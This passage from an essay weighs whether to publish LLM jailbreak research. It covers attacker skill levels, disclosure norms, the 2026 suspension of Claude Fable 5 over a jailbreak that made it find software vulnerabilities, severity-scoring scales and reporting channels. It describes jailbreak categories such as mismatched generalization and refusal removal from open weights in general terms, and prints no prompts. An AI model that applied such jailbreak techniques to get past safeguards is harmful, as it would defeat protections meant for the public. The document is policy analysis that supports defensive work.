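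Publication therefore helps people of middling ability most. Less capable people cannot apply the knowledge, and more capable people would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 1,000 people want to jailbreak a model, and a paper describes a new idea that 900 of them cannot turn into a working attack and 20 would have thought of anyway. The paper helps the other 80. If the researchers also release code that half of the 900 can run, they help another 450 people. Code matters most to less skilled attackers because skilled ones can rebuild it from the paper. This supports AISI's decision to describe the idea behind its automated search but withhold the program.

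Publishing a weakness helps defenders if they did not already know about it and if publication leads more people to work on a fix. A good fix also has to exist. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. The fix then has to reach everyone who needs it, which is easy when one company can apply it centrally but hard when thousands of people must each act.

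The outcome depends heavily on whether the attack or the repair spreads faster. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, the threat-intelligence company Open Measures found that people come across jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and promote them mainly on X. Open Measures researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says that what was once a niche hobby now has a division of labour. A published jailbreak is therefore likely to reach people who can improve it, though the findings don't show how quickly.

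### Why software is an unreliable guide

In software security, researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor and publish it after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe think this works because software is unusually easy to repair. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret achieves little.

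Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one.

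AI researchers nevertheless borrowed the software norm. When OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics used the same analogy. One of two students who rebuilt the model pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the analogy holds. For example, criminals who imitate a chief executive's voice exploit people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

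They were writing about AI as a weapon against people and institutions, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system itself. It is more like a software flaw, because a company can change the filters around its model for every customer at once. Sources disagree about how completely the company can repair the flaw. Google says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this only for close variations on a known jailbreak.

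The warning therefore applies more strongly to explanations than to individual jailbreaks. Blocking a jailbreak removes most of its value to attackers. But attackers can keep using an explanation of a general weakness to find new jailbreaks after each patch, so publishing it is safer if developers can act on it too.

### The same explanation for two kinds of model

Wei and colleagues use the term "mismatched generalization" for the idea that a model understands many forms of text in which it never learned to refuse. This idea is a good test of the framework because anyone with a chat window can use it. The balance between its usefulness to defenders and to attackers depends on whether the developer hosts the model on its own computers or has released the weights.

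| Question | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Users had found several such jailbreaks, though without the general idea | The same |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, by typing prompts | Yes, but removing refusal from the weights is more reliable |
| Does a defence exist? | A partial one, such as a classifier that reads the model's activations | Mainly safeguards in the weights, which users can edit |
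| How fast can a repair spread? | To all customers at once | Only to new releases, while old copies stay as they are |

For hosted models, publication probably favoured defenders in the long run. Attackers could use the idea immediately, but developers learned that a filter must be able to interpret anything the model can, and they could apply this to every later system. Developers of open-weight models could not fix copies that had already been downloaded, but attackers gained little because they already had easier ways to remove refusal.

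A text jailbreak could help users of open-weight models who lack the skill or hardware to edit a model themselves. But they can also download a version that someone else has edited, and Broomfield and colleagues count such uncensored models among attackers' existing options. Nobody can easily tell how many are in circulation, because people can copy them privately.

Invented numbers can illustrate the value of warning a developer before publishing a jailbreak. Suppose 20 people a day would misuse the jailbreak once it was public, and one a day if only a few attackers knew about it. The developer can fix it three days after learning of it, but would take 90 days to notice it without a warning.

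- If the researcher publishes immediately, people misuse it 60 times before the repair.
- If the researcher stays silent, people misuse it 90 times.
- If the researcher tells only the developer and publishes after the repair, people misuse it three times.

The private warning achieves nothing for a downloaded model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. Over a year, publication leads to 7,300 misuses, compared with 365 if nothing is published. These figures overstate the danger if the same people would otherwise have used an edited model. They also suggest that a developer of open-weight models benefits most from a warning before release, while it can still change the weights.

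Repair times vary widely. The US government's restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and in that time Anthropic retrained its classifier against the jailbreak that Amazon had reported. The same period also included testing and negotiations. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. By August 2026, he had received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the public cannot see how quickly companies respond, and they want an independent body to publish repair times for each model.

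### The reasons researchers give for publishing

Researchers often justify publishing papers on jailbreaks by saying that the attack is already known. This is a good reason when the paper explains an attack that people can already use, as Qi and colleagues did with attacks involving the first few tokens of a reply. It is a weaker reason when the techniques are known but nobody has combined them. The jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests combined simple public techniques, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that hundreds of the combinations worked reliably on the two weakest models. Publishing a list of the successful combinations would have saved attackers from having to search for them, even though every technique was public.

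A related reason is that attackers could easily rediscover the finding. How easily depends on the target. In FAR.AI's cost estimates, a cheap random search was enough for Grok 4.5, but none of the searches succeeded on Fable 5. It also depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe object to arguments that consider only the most capable attackers, such as governments, because many others have less talent and computing power. They add that far more people can rebuild something from a paper than could have thought of it themselves.

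Researchers who study a model's internals often point out that their attack needs white-box access. This requirement protects closed models unless the attack produces text that also works on models other than the one studied, as some of Ehghaghi and colleagues' attack text did. It gives open-weight models little protection, because almost anyone can get white-box access to them.

Researchers may also defend publication by saying that they warned the developers. A warning justifies publication if the developers understood the report, had time to act on it and could repair the weakness. Warning one company doesn't protect the customers of another company whose model has the same flaw. AISI warned Anthropic and OpenAI about its automated search but still withheld important details.

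### Jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves

Another argument for publishing is that attackers may already have better jailbreaks than researchers do. Developers patch the jailbreaks they see, so anyone with a good one has a reason to hide it. If skilled attackers are hiding their best jailbreaks, withholding research protects the public less than it seems to, and publishing it may mostly inform defenders.

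Some indirect evidence supports this. People sell jailbreaks on Telegram, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may sell one on a black market if no legitimate channel pays well, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. But neither fact shows how many hidden jailbreaks exist or how good they are. Hoarding a jailbreak for a hosted model is risky because it can stop working whenever the developer updates its filters. Using it also exposes it to the developer. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks after people had used them.

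Even if a few skilled people already have a hidden stockpile of jailbreaks, publishing one makes it available to everyone in the Goldilocks zone. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to report a jailbreak to developers than to publish it. It does support publishing an explanation when outside researchers need one to find similar weaknesses before attackers use them.

Many papers offer defenders much less than that. On ICLR Blogposts, Rando asks researchers to distinguish between finding a new vulnerability and finding a better attack on a known one, such as an attack that raises the success rate on already vulnerable models by 5 percent. Researchers already know that role-play and encoded text can jailbreak models, so they learn little from a new fictional scenario or a new code. Rando thinks researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason, such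 as breaking a defence that its builders claim is robust or studying a new kind of product.

Rando's complaint is about scientific value, but it also applies to security. Developers learn little they can use from a small improvement to a known attack, while attackers may get a slightly better tool. He reports that some colleagues replied that researchers cannot easily judge the importance of their own work and that reviewers should help. He accepts this but still thinks it useful for researchers to reflect on what they choose to study. Others replied that incremental work attracts people to the field and builds knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather they worked on more promising problems.

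Another reply is that developers need strong attacks to test and train their models, as experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest. In partial answer, Rando notes that researchers still measure robustness with the original gradient-search attack rather than its slightly improved successors. If developers do need a stronger attack, its inventor can share the program with them privately.

### The suspension of Fable 5

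Deciding what to publish is harder when people disagree about how dangerous a jailbreak is. In June 2026, a leading model went offline worldwide because of such a disagreement, although nobody had published the jailbreak.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about it first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*).

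On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon described the jailbreak to Trump administration officials, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

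The formal order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It imposed export controls that barred every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 went offline at about 10 p.m., three days after its release.

Anthropic complied but disputed the severity of the jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks like this one would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris,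 who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the questions in the report were ones ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government had overreacted.

Officials disagreed. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national-security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the report.

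Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, while the officials were concerned about what the model behind the safeguards could do. Anthropic later confirmed that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written.

These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. They are less informative about whether the same technique could have made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but comparing models on easy vulnerabilities cannot establish that. Applying the technique to difficult ones would be a more direct test.

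On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the old safeguards were already strong when the government imposed the controls.

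### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common scale, which it drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The first detailed version, published in July as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The score has four parts:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
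- **Breadth** is the range of attacks the jailbreak works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to find the level. They can then raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they cannot lower it.

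Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other available tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of a way into many systems before anyone could defend them. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks and gets CJS-4.

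Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it also lets a careless developer lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of everyone else's models. If one company releases a model that freely helps with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model no longer gives attackers anything new. That jailbreak then looks less serious, even though the danger to the public has risen.

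The scale also scores discoverability. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero, and a public one gets the full score. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the technique has not changed. An explanation is harder to score because its main effect may be to make other jailbreaks easier to find, including ones nobody has rated yet.

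Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain. The scale it drafted therefore supports its own side of the dispute, though Amazon, whose report started the dispute, is also helping to develop the scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the wider concern that developers should not own the standard by which others judge their models. It suggests giving the work to an established security body such as OWASP, where its author helped found a competing scoring project.

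Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US government agencies used these scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system was. The government has since replaced that approach. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot matters much less than the same jailbreak of a model that can operate a company's servers.

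The Frontier Model Forum has since published version 1.0 of a similar scale. Tom's Hardware reports that the scale grades jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four comparable qualities, which it groups into severity and likelihood. Capability gain again matters most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. The Forum says ordinary security practices and platform policies should deal with a jailbreak rated zero, but stresses that such a jailbreak isn't necessarily harmless. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

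*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four measures, including how long a jailbreak keeps working, from a single exchange to a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and then choose a response proportionate to the risk. If officials had done this in June, they could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before deciding whether to impose controls.

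### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Researchers can privately warn a developer about a jailbreak only if the developer accepts such reports. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Nondisclosure agreement that covers even repaired jailbreaks |
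| Anthropic, for cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Open to anyone, but unpaid | No such agreement; researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, for the same four kinds of weapon | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Nondisclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Jailbreaks excluded from their disclosure programmes | Google offers feedback buttons and a legal form, with no promise of action |

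Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the Fable 5 suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because of outside pressure rather than a difference in danger. They also suggest that some companies may prefer not to receive reports at all because a record of known risks could help people who later sue them. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper sent the unanswered report to SpaceXAI and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for their developers.

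Nondisclosure agreements that keep dangerous details from attackers can also keep those details from other developers. It is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company under such an agreement is allowed to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign and have no other safe way to report a jailbreak. If they publish it out of frustration, attackers may get it before any developer has fixed the weakness.

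Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers private but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. A researcher could then publish an explanation of a weakness without releasing the prompts that exploit it. The two also want researchers to be free to warn governments and every affected developer from the start.

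In the longer term, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Developers are free to ignore the reports.
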